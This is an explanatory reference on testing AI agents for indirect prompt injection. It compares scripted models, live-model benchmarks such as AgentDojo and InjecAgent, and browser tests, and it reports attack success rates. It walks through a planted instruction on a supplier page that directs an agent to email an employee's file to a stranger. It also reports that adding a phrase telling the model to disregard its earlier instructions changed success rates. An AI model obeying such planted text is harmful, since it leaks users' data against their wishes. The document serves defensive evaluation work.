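# Testing AI agents for security with mock targets, live models and real browsers

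## What is being attacked, and what does each kind of test replace?

An AI agent is a language model with code that lets it repeatedly read outside content and act through tools on a user's behalf. Agents browse the web, answer email, edit files and fill in forms. Security testers want to know whether a stranger who controls some of the content an agent reads can also control what the agent does. They test this against either a scripted stand-in for the model, a live model with simulated tools and pages, or the complete agent in a real browser. The meaning of a result depends on which parts of the agent the testers left in place.

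The attack is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that the agent will read while working for its user. The term comes from Greshake and colleagues' paper *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In a direct injection, the user types the malicious text. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also draws this distinction. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) prefers the name "agent hijacking". Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the weakness to the architecture of current agents, which combines the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted data in one input. The agent can then mistake text in an email or a web page for an instruction.

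### One attack, step by step

An employee asks an agent to fill in an expense form. The agent has to open a supplier's web page and copy the invoice number, date and amount into the form. It can also read the employee's files and send email, because other tasks need those tools. Someone has planted an instruction on the supplier's page for the agent to email one of the employee's files to a stranger. The attacker could be the supplier or anyone who can post a comment on the page.

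The agent can't protect itself by ignoring the page, because the page also holds the values and controls that the task requires. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own form-filling agent in *AdvSim2Real*.

The agent works in a loop. Its code sends the model the request and a description of the tools, the model returns a proposed action, and the code carries out the action, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for models that operate a desktop, describes the same arrangement. The model never operates the browser directly but returns calls such as a click at certain coordinates, which the developer's application runs in its own environment, sending back one result per call. The input grows with the conversation, as OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains for a coding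 agent, so a planted instruction that enters early will normally still be there several steps later, unless the code trims it.

From the page to the consequence, the attack on the expense form has to pass through six steps.

1. The page loads. The browser fetches the supplier's page, including the planted instruction.
2. Software turns the page into text or a screenshot. Hashmi and colleagues give their agent an accessibility tree, a structured text listing of the labels, fields and buttons on a page. The choice of format matters. Chhabria, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web-Browsing Agents*, a post for the testing company Promptfoo, reports that conversion to text often keeps words that the browser never displays to a person. A screenshot would leave them out.
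3. The model reads the result. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, use the term "exposure state" for the agent's input at the first step that contains the planted text. No monitor could notice the attack in that input any earlier.
4. The model proposes an action. It may propose to type the amount into the form, or to send an email with the file attached.
5. A monitor allows or blocks the action. A monitor is ordinary code outside the model, for instance a rule that permits email only to addresses within the company. Persuasive text on a page has no effect on such a rule. Some agents have no monitor, and then every proposal passes.
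6. The action takes effect. The message leaves with the file, or it fails because the agent has no permission to open that file. The Frontier Model Forum makes the general point that one and the same injection may do little inside a tightly confined agent and leak data from an agent with broad access to files and stored credentials.

### Three kinds of test

A test harness is the program that sets up a test, runs it against a target, records what happened and scores the result. (The Frontier Model Forum instead uses "harness" to mean the agent's own code around the model.) The target is whatever the harness attacks, which can be a stand-in, a model behind an API, or a complete agent.

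A mock test uses scripted replies instead of calling a model. "Mocked" is ambiguous, so this reference draws its own distinction between two kinds of mock test. A team may replace the whole agent with a stub, a few lines of code that accept the expense task and return a fixed record such as "form submitted, one email sent". This tests only whether the harness starts the run, stores the record and scores that email as a successful attack. Or the team may keep the real agent code and replace only the model. When the agent code asks for the next action, it gets a prewritten reply, such as a call to the email tool with the file attached. The code must parse that call, pass it to the monitor and, if the monitor allows it, hand it to the tool. The test can therefore reveal faults in any of these parts, none of which run with a stub.

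People also use "mock" for simulated tools given to a live model, but this is a different kind of test. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) uses the term "mock tools" for an experiment in which real language models made all the choices. This report classes that as a live-model test because it calls a real model through its API and simulates the tools and pages.

Live-model tests differ in how much of the world they simulate. *InjecAgent* (2024) uses a simple setup in which the harness gives the model a prewritten tool response containing the attacker's instruction, then checks the agent's next action. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), the agent calls a series of tools, and the harness adds the planted text to the output of one of them. *AgentDojo* (2024), by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, simulates more, with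 email, banking, travel and Slack environments that keep their state. A message the agent sends changes the stored data, and code can check for that change afterwards. A test can also combine simulated and real parts. When CAISI extended AgentDojo, its staff gave the agent a command line on a Linux system inside a container, where the agent downloaded a program and actually ran it.

A browser test runs the complete agent with a real browser. The page loads as it would for the supplier's customers, the agent's own software converts it, and a click lands on whatever the browser has drawn at that spot.

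| Step | Stub for the whole agent | Scripted model in real agent code | Live-model test | Browser test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page loads | absent | usually simulated | simulated | real |
| Page becomes text or screenshot | absent | real if the team includes that code | usually simulated | real |
| Model reads it | absent | no model | real | real |
| Model proposes an action | absent | scripted | real | real |
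| Monitor allows or blocks | absent | real | real if the team includes it | real |
| Action takes effect | absent | usually simulated | usually simulated | real, on test accounts |

Hashmi and colleagues ran the same 150 form-filling tasks in both of the settings described in the last two columns. In the simulated version, a second language model predicts the next page after each action. In the other, the agent works in a real Chromium browser. They planted instructions only in the simulated version, so the browser runs measure how well the agent fills in forms, not whether anyone can hijack it there.

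### Reach, proposal and effect

The six steps can be grouped into three parts. The decomposition below is again this reference's own, a bookkeeping device and not a result from the literature:

P(harm) = P(instruction reaches the model) × P(model proposes the attacker's action, given that the instruction reached it) × P(action takes effect, given that the model proposed it)

We can call the three factors reach, proposal and effect. Reach covers loading the page, converting it and getting it into the model's input. Proposal is the model's response, and effect covers the monitor and everything after it. Multiplying the factors follows the chain rule of probability, and is exact as long as each event requires the one before it. That is a reasonable assumption for the expense form, since the model has no other reason to write to the stranger's address. But proposal and effect are no longer fully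 separate when an attack needs several actions in a row. If the monitor refuses to let the agent open the file, for example, the refusal goes back into the model's input and may change what the model proposes next.

A mock test with a scripted model sets the proposal factor to 0 or 1, because the team has written a reply that either sends the file or doesn't. The formula doesn't apply when a stub replaces the whole agent. A live-model test usually sets reach to 1 by putting the planted text straight into the model's input, then measures proposal and simulates effect. A browser test measures the product of the factors. Multiplying factors that were measured separately may or may not predict that product.

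If testers do not check that an attack reaches the agent, their results can be badly wrong. Shaw audited a benchmark for tool-using agents and found that its harness delivered a planted text only if one field of the test description matched one of four fixed phrases. In 39 of 43 attacks (91%), the field matched none of them, so the text never reached the agent. The harness showed no error and still counted these runs as attacks. Shaw's own harness checks before each run that the planted text has a valid place in the environment and that the user's task will lead the agent to read it.

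With delivery repaired, the same work shows that planted text can reach a model without the model proposing to act on it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and followed it in none. With the earlier harness, this model's measured attack success rate was 62.8%. Shaw's paper is a single-author preprint with a small set of attacks fixed in advance. By its own confidence intervals, zero successes in 43 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 8%, so the result does not show that the model is safe. It is still evidence about the model, and not only about the harness, because the model is confirmed to have read the text in 41 runs.

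If the stranger receives no file in a hundred runs of a browser test, the conversion may have dropped the instruction, the model may have disregarded it, or the monitor may have stopped the email. Testers need a log of the model's inputs and proposals to tell which happened.

### Attack success rate and benign completion

The main result is usually the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker reaches the goal. This rate can depend heavily on how "reached" is defined. Suppose the employee's task also involves emailing the finished form to the accounts department. A harness that counts any use of the email tool as a successful attack will count an agent as hijacked even if it only did what the employee asked. Shaw re-scored 258 recorded attack runs and found a success rate of 21.7% when counting by the name of the tool, but 1.2% when counting by what the call contained.

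Even sensible definitions of a successful attack can produce very different success rates. Jia and colleagues scored the same runs of an 8-billion-parameter model on AgentDojo's banking tasks in two ways. The model made a harmful call containing the attacker's details, such as an account number, in 48% of runs, but fully achieved the attacker's goal in only 34%. A transfer to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line counts only under the looser definition. For web agents, *WASP*, a 2025 benchmark, reports partial success in up to 86% of cases, though the agents often failed to complete the attacker's goal. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes this focus on end-to-end consequences, rather than only on whether a model follows a planted string, as characteristic of web-agent benchmarks.

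Other definitions are stricter still. In the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also met criteria for concealing it. Participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and success rates ran from 0.5% to 8.5%. These are low figures next to the 86% in WASP, but they count something much harder to achieve, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that every one of the models fell to at least one attack. (Success also depends on whether the attackers may revise their text as they go, which those participants could.)

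An agent that crashes when it opens the supplier's page has an attack success rate of zero, and so does one whose monitor blocks every action. The attack success rate therefore means little without benign completion, the share of runs without an attack in which the agent finishes the user's task. For the expense form, a state check can show whether the agent finished the task, using code to compare the submitted fields with the correct values.

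This problem arose with one of Shaw's models, a 7-billion-parameter coding model that failed all ten trivial tool-use tasks because it wrote free text where the agent code expected a tool call. Shaw lists its security as unmeasurable, which seems right. Debenedetti and colleagues saw a milder form of the same effect in models from 2024. The more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and a likely reason is that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even after the injection has worked. A team that upgrades its model could therefore see its attack success rate rise even if the new model is no more likely to fall for an injection.

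Debenedetti and colleagues also report how often the agent completes the user's task during an attack without harmful side effects. This rate catches damage that the other two miss. Hashmi and colleagues measured only completion. Their attacker just had to stop the task, and they did not record how often it made the agent take a specific action. Their untrained agent finished 74.89% of its tasks without an attack, but 23.00% when a frontier model planted the instructions. On the expense form, such an attacker could leave the employee with a wrong or empty form in most runs while the attack success rate, which counts only runs where the file is stolen, stayed at zero.

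## What can a test with a scripted model show?

When a team keeps the real agent code and scripts only the model, it decides in advance whether the model will obey the planted instruction. Any unexpected result must come from the script or the code around it, such as the monitor, tools, log or harness. Two scripts are enough for most purposes, one that always obeys the planted instruction and one that never does.

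### Two scripts for the expense form

The team first saves a copy of the supplier's page with the invoice number, date and amount, and a planted instruction below them. No model will read the instruction, so a recognisable marker is enough. The team also sets up a mail server that stores outgoing messages instead of delivering them, and a dummy file containing a unique string, so that code can recognise the file in any message. The monitor has the rule from the earlier example, which permits email only to addresses within the company. Suppose the agent also has a detector, which here means code that raises an alarm, but doesn't intervene, when a proposed action looks like an attack.

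The never-obeys script contains the replies of a model that does only its assigned task. It opens the page, copies the three values into the form, submits the form and emails a copy to the accounts department. A state check should then find the right values in the form and one message in the outbox. There should be no alarms or blocked actions, and the harness should record that the attack failed.

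The always-obeys script opens the page and the employee's file, then proposes an email to the stranger with the file attached. The alarm should go off, the monitor should block the email, and the outbox should stay empty. The log should contain both the proposal and the monitor's refusal.

A scripted model that returns a fixed list of replies carries out the attack even when the planted instruction never arrived. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, a fixed list would have carried out all 43 attacks and hidden the delivery fault. A better script searches its input for the marker and proposes the email only when the marker is there. This takes a few more lines of code and also tests delivery.

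The team also needs to run the always-obeys script once with the monitor switched off. While the monitor works, neither script produces a successful attack, so a scoring rule that always returned "attack failed" would look correct. With the monitor off, the email reaches the outbox and the harness has to report a successful attack.

| Fault | Always-obeys script | Never-obeys script |
|---|---|---|
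| Dead detector | no alarm when the script proposes the theft | looks normal |
| Permission left open | the file turns up in the outbox | looks normal |
| Monitor blocks too much | looks normal | the form or the email to accounts is missing |
| Scoring rule counts any email as an attack | looks normal with the monitor off | the harness reports a successful attack |
| Scoring rule never reports an attack | visible only with the monitor off | looks normal |
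| Broken log | the proposal or the refusal is missing | form entries are missing |
| Planted text not delivered | the script finds no marker and proposes no theft | looks normal |

Some detectors scan incoming text instead of proposed actions. Both scripts load the same page, so these detectors should raise an alarm in both runs, and the team needs a clean copy of the page to check for false alarms. If the detector is itself a language model, the team has to script it too, and the run then shows only that the alarm is connected to the rest of the system.

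These scripts also propose well-formed actions, because their writers know the format. Real models sometimes return an empty reply or a broken tool call. A team can add scripts that do the same, and some tools already supply them.

### Scripted models in existing tools

The open-source scanner garak sends attack prompts to language models and checks the replies. Its documentation calls the model under test a "generator" and lists several generators made for testing. One always returns an empty string, another returns no value at all, and others return a fixed string, the last message they received, or varying filler text. Another puts a simulated reasoning trace, 2,000 characters long by default, before the answer. These stand-ins don't simulate obeying or refusing, but they can help find a detector that crashes on an empty reply. The one that repeats its input can also expose a detector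 that counts an attack as successful whenever the attack's own words appear in the output. garak's *Basic test* is only a smoke test of its core code. It sends empty strings to the generator that returns empty strings and scores the result with a detector called "always.Pass".

The small server that comes with 0DIN's Scanner tool is a closer match to the two expense-form scripts. 0DIN's *Mock LLM* lists "safe", "vulnerable" and "mixed" modes for it, with expected attack success rates of about 0%, 100% and 50%. If a scan in vulnerable mode reported 60%, the team would know that the fault was in the scanner or its configuration. Mixed mode is the default and produces a realistic-looking report, which someone could mistake for a real finding. The server is a chat endpoint, so a team would probably have to extend it to return tool calls in order to test an agent's tools and monitor.

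PyRIT, a red-teaming toolkit from Microsoft, has a text target that writes each prompt to the screen or another output stream, for instance so that a person can enter it somewhere by hand. A team can use this target to check the prompts, but it returns no replies. To get scripted replies, the team can subclass PyRIT's base target and override only the method that sends the prompt. PyRIT still validates the conversation before it calls that method.

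Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, also lets a team write and register its own model class, according to UK AISI's *Model APIs*. That class could return prepared tool calls instead of calling a commercial API. UK AISI's *Extensions* lists "approvers", which approve, modify or reject tool calls, and hooks for logging. These resemble the monitor and log in the expense-form test, so Inspect seems well suited to building that test.

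Benchmarks for tool-using agents often contain a gold action sequence, the calls that solve a task correctly. Much like the never-obeys script, replaying this sequence shows that the task is solvable and that the scoring code accepts the solution. But the replay tests only the code that those calls run. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), an audit of simulated tool environments, acknowledges this limit in its own results. A clean run cannot show whether a fault is unreachable by any sequence or only missed by the gold ones. The auditors therefore inserted extra calls by hand into 1,120 gold sequences to reach a suspected fault.

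They also found tools in AgentDojo that ignore some of their arguments. One reserves a rental car and repeats the end time in its success message, but never stores it. Another invites a person to Slack without using the email address, so a state check could not distinguish an invitation to a colleague from one to an attacker if only the address differed. A team can find such tools by running an always-obeys script and comparing each argument of the call with what the tool stored.

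### Recorded replies

A team can record a real model's replies once and play them back later instead of writing replies by hand. Recordings keep the model's usual formatting, including its mistakes, and playing them back requires no model calls. But each reply answers one particular request, and may no longer fit when the requests change.

Suppose the team records a model that sends the employee's file to the stranger. A developer then adds a line to the agent's instructions telling the model never to email files. On playback the file still goes out, because the model produced the recorded replies under the old instructions, so the test can't show whether the new line helps. Replacing the model causes the same problem. Changing the monitor causes a less obvious one. If the monitor refuses to open the file under a new rule, the next recorded reply still attaches the file, which the agent never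 obtained. A live model would have received the refusal and might have done something else.

How soon the team notices an outdated recording depends on how the playback code chooses replies. If the code requires an exact match with the recorded request, even a changed date in the prompt will stop the test, and developers may start re-recording without checking what changed. If it plays replies in order regardless of the request, the test keeps passing even when the replies no longer fit the requests. One reasonable compromise is to store the model's name, the prompt and the tool descriptions with each recording and refuse playback when any of them has changed.

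Changes to web pages can also break a test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop. OSWorld's scoring code looked for particular elements on live websites, and later changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section. This lowered one agent's measured performance by 28 percentage points. A recorded click on a button that has since moved would fail for the same reason.

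Recordings stay useful longer when they test scoring code, because the recorded actions are then just input and it doesn't matter which prompt produced them. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) uses recordings this way on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, each with a database. The researchers fed recorded runs to the benchmark's own scoring function without calling a model. An intact successful run scored 1.0. The same run scored 0.0 after they corrupted one database entry, and a run with a wrong answer also scored 0.0. This is good evidence that the scoring code responds to content and not just to the shape of a call.

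Replaying can also correct published results. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a general-purpose agent that ranked poorly on τ-bench, largely because many of its runs ended in a way that left them ungraded. Replaying its recorded actions through a repaired version of the environment raised its accuracy on 41 tasks from 0.30 to 0.43. A competing agent's score changed by at most 2.5 points because its runs already had grades. However, most of the first agent's gain came from tasks whose correct solution only reads the database. τ-bench passes an agent on those tasks whenever the database is unchanged at the end, so the agent may have earned some of the points with very little skill.

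### Agents that do nothing

The simplest script is an agent that returns immediately without taking any action. It should finish no tasks, so any points it scores come from a mistake in the tasks or the scoring. Zhu and colleagues ran one on τ-bench, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

The cause is the same rule about an unchanged database. Some customers in τ-bench ask for things the airline's policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent looks up the booking, finds the restriction and declines. The benchmark then checks that the database is unchanged, so an agent that never looked up the booking can also pass. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports a similar defect in 5 of 115 retail tasks (4.3%), which an empty run passes. The small difference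 from 6% may come from different versions of the benchmark or slightly different criteria.

Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that prints the entire database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because for a few tasks the scoring code only checked that the right answer appeared somewhere in the reply. In WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, they found that a model judge accepted an empty reply when the expected answer was "N/A". *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a similar failure in another benchmark, where an agent read a book chapter, stopped without writing the requested summary, and received full credit.

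These checks take almost no effort, yet according to Zhu and colleagues' assessment tables, nine of the ten benchmarks they examined reported no result for a trivial agent. The omission is worse for a security test, which uses benign completion to expose an agent that looks secure only because it does nothing. If the harness gives the do-nothing agent 38% on benign completion, an agent that scores 45% may be barely working.

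Scoring rules for attacks can overcount successes in the same way. Zhu and colleagues improved CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can exploit flaws in web applications. For one type of attack, its scoring code checked that a certain command appeared in the database log but not that it had run, which overestimated success by 32.5%. For another, the harness counted any contact with a forbidden server as a success. In trial runs that the team calls "mock execution", agents passed this check so consistently that the researchers suspected a bug. The agents could contact the server directly, without attacking the application, and closing this shortcut lowered success rates by 10%. The same error in the expense-form test would be to count a theft whenever a message reached the stranger's mailbox, even if the harness had sent it.

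### A simulated model compared with two real ones

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, used the same tasks and monitors with both a scripted model and real ones, so the results can be compared directly. They built 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five of the tools read things such as web pages, files and email, and the other seven take actions such as sending a message, deleting a file or changing a setting on industrial equipment. A harmful instruction enters through one of the reading steps. The state check compares what the agent did with what the user's request authorised, independently of the defence under test.

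They wrote four monitors of increasing strictness. On the expense form, the weakest would permit or forbid the email tool as a whole. The task needs email, so the theft would pass. The next monitor also checks the arguments of each call, such as the recipient's address, but its checks are naive and may miss an address written in an unusual way. The third hardens these checks and catches more such tricks. The strictest permits only the specific actions the task needs, perhaps one message to the accounts department, and adds a rule against sending confidential data out.

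The researchers then collected 33 attack variants that would do harm if executed and counted how many each monitor would admit. The counts were 27, 18, 6 and 1. They depend only on the monitors' code, so they required no assumption about any model. The researchers also simulated a fully compromised model that always obeys and tries every attack they had. The last two columns below come from live runs with two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B.

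| Monitor | Variants admitted (of 33) | Attack success, always-obeying model | Attack success, 1.5B model | Attack success, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool allow-list | 27 | 92% | 42% | 67% |
| Naive argument checks | 18 | 92% | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 62% | 9% | 22% |
| Task-specific permissions | 1 | 23% | 1% | 8% |

In every row, the always-obeying model is an upper limit on the live results, as expected. With real models, the naive and hardened checks look equally good, because the live runs used static attacks that never varied how the arguments were written. The mock test found that the naive check lets through three times as many variants as the hardened one, but a team with only the live results might keep it.

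The 23% for the strictest monitor corresponds to 3 of the 13 tasks. The monitor lets through actions that the policy allows but whose content is bad, such as a false statement in a report the agent is supposed to write. The researchers rate none of these actions as severe. They scored each run by its worst action on a ten-point harm scale, and the average was 0.69. It rose to 1.62 when each rule in the policy had a 20% chance of being missing. A missing rule is the "permission left open" from the expense form.

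Other parts of the study depend on how often the model obeys, and there the researchers had to assume a formula:

P(obey) = σ(a + u + b·s − d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here a is the model's basic susceptibility, u an adjustment for the task, s the strength of the attack, b the weight given to s, and d the protection from defences in the prompt. With the default a of −1.1, and u and s at zero, the simulated model obeys 25% of the time. A warning in the prompt, with d set to 1.5, lowers this to about 7%. These values are not based on measurements, and the results depend on them. When the researchers varied a from −4 to 4, attack success against the prompt warning rose from 2.2% to 98.2%. With the strictest monitor, it rose from 0.5% to 7.7%, the highest it could go.

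They then measured obedience in the 1.5B model at six levels of attack strength. According to the formula, obedience should rise with each level. Without a warning in the prompt, the measured rates were 4%, 21%, 50%, 4%, 0% and 4%. Even with only 24 samples per level, these rates are clearly inconsistent with the formula (p ≈ 10⁻⁹). The levels were actually different kinds of persuasion that don't lie on a single scale. At the two highest levels, only about half of the outputs were readable as tool calls, so the low rates there may reflect confusion rather than resistance. The prompt warning had no detectable effect in this experiment. In the later runs with all 13 tasks, it again barely changed the 1.5B model's obedience (67% to 65%) but lowered the 7B model's from 86% to 55%, so a single value of d could not have described both.

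A simulated model with known parameters is still useful for testing the measuring code. Without this test, a team would not know how far to trust the code on a real model. Aljumaily and colleagues had their code estimate the parameters of a simulated model they had programmed. It estimated the effect of the prompt warning almost exactly (1.49 against a true 1.5). Its estimates of the other two parameters were off by about a third, though their 95% intervals included the true values.

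The simulated and live results differ most for persistent attackers. One defence marked untrusted text to set it apart from the user's request and added a detector, which was the same model prompted to act as a classifier. In the simulation, an attacker with up to 25 attempts always got past this defence, because the researchers had assumed that such defences wear down with each attempt. In the live runs, the 7B model let through none of 156 attacks. For the 1.5B model, the researchers calculated an attack success rate of 38% over ten attempts. They say in the abstract that the 7B result contradicts the assumed wearing-down, which is a slight overstatement, because static attacks don't adapt to a detector and so can't wear it down. The prediction about adaptive attackers remains untested. The live runs do show that merely repeating these attacks is not enough.

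The simulation was also wrong about ordinary work. It predicted a benign completion of 100% for the undefended agent, but the real 1.5B model reached 50%. This model made unauthorised calls in 40% of its runs without an attack. The strictest monitor blocked such calls and raised benign completion to 71%, whereas the simulation had predicted a small loss. The model also produced empty or unreadable output in 13% of its attack runs, which no script had imitated. The 7B model had few of these problems, but results from these two models provide little evidence about the far more capable ones that companies now deploy.

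The simulation's successful predictions were about the code. It predicted that attacks of this kind would get past the strictest monitor on only one of the 13 tasks, where the planted text is an instruction to put a false statement in a permitted report. In the live runs, every successful attack on that monitor came from this task. The agreement is partly built in, because the monitor's permissions and the state check use the same list of authorised actions. With each model, there were 12 attack runs per task and 156 in total. On the vulnerable task, the attack succeeded in all 12 runs with the 7B model but in only 2 with the 1.5B model, which gives overall success rates of 7.7% and 1.3%. A script that always follows the planted instructions could have found the vulnerable task, and therefore the 7.7% ceiling for these attacks, without calling a model. But it could not have predicted the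 2 successes out of 12, because that number depends on how often a particular model follows a particular text.

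## What does calling a live model add?

Calling a live model lets testers measure how often it follows planted instructions, instead of assuming a rate as they must with a script. The measured rate depends on the model, but also on how they built the simulation and how they decide whether an attack succeeded.

### A test case in AgentDojo

In one task from AgentDojo's simulated bank, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a text file. One of the attacker's goals there is to have money sent to the attacker's account. The bank is a collection of data objects, and its 11 tools are ordinary Python functions that read or change those objects.

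Some stored texts contain slots where an outsider could plausibly have written something, such as the body of an email. The harness uses each task's gold action sequence to find the slots the agent should read, and plants the attacker's instruction there. This makes the delivery fault that Shaw found in another benchmark much less likely, as long as the agent roughly follows the gold sequence.

The live model then works on the task until it stops. One piece of code checks whether the agent paid the bill by comparing the bank's state before and after the run and reading the agent's final answer. A second checks in the same way whether the attacker got the money. An agent that gives up halfway fails both checks.

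*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that testers can also give the agent the attacker's goal as if it were the user's own request. If the agent can't achieve that goal even then, its failure to do so during an attack is little evidence that it can resist the attack.

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and paired every task with every goal in the same environment. This gives 629 cases: 40 × 6 for email and other office work, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for the bank. (Later papers count 949, probably because the benchmark has grown.) The team estimated in 2024 that running all 629 cases with GPT-4o cost about US$35, and the 97 tasks without an attack another US$4, or roughly 4 to 6 cents per run.

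### Prewritten and imitated tools

*InjecAgent* starts each test in the middle of a task, with a prewritten tool result, as if the agent had already called the right tool for the user's request. It tests only what the agent does next. Attacks that steal data need two actions, one to fetch the data and one to send it, so GPT-4 generates the data that the first action returns. The benchmark combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases, each of which needs only one or two replies from the agent under test.

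This approach uses few resources, but it leaves out most of the agent's work. The harness doesn't test whether the agent would have called the right tool or finished the user's task. In the result that the agent reads, the slot also contains only the attacker's instruction, whereas a real attacker might hide it in an otherwise normal review or email. The researchers list this as a limitation.

They also leave invalid outputs out of their main success rate, such as those where the agent breaks the required format or calls the user's tool a second time. The rate therefore describes only how the model behaves when its output is valid. If 40% of a model's attacked runs are invalid, its score is based on the other 60%, and two models may be scored on different cases.

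The average success rate also depends on the choice of slots. Attacks succeeded more often in slots that can hold almost any text, such as the body of a tweet, than in narrow ones, such as the name of a calendar event. A benchmark with more free-text slots would therefore probably produce higher rates for the same models. Success was also more strongly associated with the user's request than with the attacker's goal.

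ToolEmu, another simulated environment, uses a language model in place of working tools. The model reads a tool's description and the agent's call, then makes up a plausible result. A second language model judges how the agent did. Because nobody has to program the tools, ToolEmu could include 330 of them, compared with 74 in AgentDojo. *InjecAgent* drew its tools from ToolEmu's.

A failure that occurs with invented results might not happen with real tools, and ToolEmu's developers had people check this. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that in prompt injection tests, the planted text could also reach and fool the model that imitates the tools or the model that judges the run. The imitated bank might then confirm a transfer that a real bank would reject. People who check whether failures look realistic would not necessarily notice this, and ToolEmu's developers built it to study vague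 instructions from users, not attacks. AgentDojo avoids this problem because its tools and checks are code, not models.

### What depends on the model

A team can't infer from a model's general ability how often it will obey injected instructions. On AgentDojo, two models from 2024 completed similar shares of the tasks without an attack, 69.0% for GPT-4o and 66.6% for Claude 3 Opus. But the same attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o and 11.3% against Claude 3 Opus.

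Small changes to the planted text also affect the attack success rate. The rate fell from 45.8% to 23.7% when the text addressed GPT-4o by the name of a different model, but rose only to 47.7% when the text used the correct names of the model and the user. Instructions worked best near the end of a tool result.

The same change to an attack can raise its success rate against one model and lower it against another. In *InjecAgent*, adding a standard phrase that tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions raised the success rate against GPT-4 from 23.6% to 47.0%. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) ran the same two versions against GPT-4o, and adding the phrase lowered the success rate from 8.3% to 3.8%, perhaps because it made the attack easier to recognise.

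The agent code around the model can matter just as much. The GPT-4 agent with the 23.6% rate wrote its tool calls as text in a format described in the prompt. The same attacks succeeded in 6.6% of cases against a GPT-4 version trained to make tool calls directly. A team needs to record the exact model version and how the agent calls tools, because a result for "GPT-4" could come from either setup.

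A live model also lets testers measure defences that work through the prompt. Debenedetti and colleagues repeated the user's request after every tool result, which lowered GPT-4o's attack success rate to 27.8%. It also raised the share of tasks the model completed when not under attack from 69.0% to 85.5%, presumably because the repetition kept the model on task. Such effects don't always carry over to other models, as Aljumaily and colleagues found with their prompt warning.

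Filters that are themselves language models need live tests for the same reason. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested one that they call the Sanitizer. It receives the user's request and each tool result, and rewrites the result without anything that looks like a planted instruction. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the Sanitizer lowered attack success from 57.7% to zero, and raised the share of user tasks completed during an attack from 50.0% to 69.2%. Benign completion fell from 83.0% to 74.1%. (The undefended agent's 83.0% is well above the 69.0% from 2024, and the 2024 paper itself gives both 47.7% and 57.7% for attacks on undefended GPT-4o. Baselines from different tables need checking before anyone compares them.)

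### Variation between runs

Bhagwatkar and colleagues checked whether the filter had caused the drop in benign completion by examining the nine tasks where completion had dropped in at least two of three repeated runs. In two, the filter had removed information that the agent needed. In the other seven, the information was still there and the agent made a mistake. With one run per task, the team could easily have blamed the filter for all nine.

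A live model can give different replies to identical input, because it normally chooses each word partly at random. Testers can reduce this variation by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the model takes the most probable word each time. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo at this setting. It makes comparisons between models steadier, but a single run at temperature zero can't show that an attack succeeds once in fifty attempts at the settings a product uses.

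Published error margins usually describe something else. For GPT-4o's 47.7% on 629 cases, Debenedetti and colleagues give a 95% interval of ±3.9 percentage points, which follows from the standard formula:

1.96 × √(0.477 × 0.523 / 629) ≈ 0.039

The formula treats the 629 cases as independent, but they come from only 97 tasks and 27 goals, and a model that carries out an attacker's goal in one task will often do so in another. The uncertainty about new tasks and goals is therefore probably larger than the interval shows. The interval also doesn't separate differences between cases from differences between repeated runs of one case.

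### How the scorer changes the result

DeepSeek Harness is an open-source agent framework. ("Harness" here means the agent's own code, as it does for the Frontier Model Forum.) *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of tests that a team at Tencent ran in August 2026 with live calls to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The team kept the framework's real code and replaced only the tools. Six simulated tools delivered web pages, documents, emails and other content. Eight more recorded sensitive actions, such as sending an email or moving money, without carrying them out.

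The team combined 16 kinds of content with 35 attacker goals and presented each combination once as plain text and once as a file, which gave 1,120 cases. They ran each case with 13 wordings of the attack, including one that stated the goal plainly, for a total of 14,560 runs. Two judges scored every run.

The first judge is code with fixed rules. If the attacker's goal requires an action, full success means the agent called the right tool with the expected details, such as the attacker's address. A call with a wrong detail counts as partial compliance. The second judge is a language model. It reads the record of the run, the user's task and the attacker's goal, then chooses between full success, partial compliance and failure.

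| Judge | Full success | Partial compliance | Failure | Judge error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code judge | 819 (5.6%) | 298 (2.0%) | 13,443 (92.4%) | 0 |
| Model judge | 772 (5.3%) | 1,060 (7.3%) | 12,719 (87.4%) | 9 (0.1%) |

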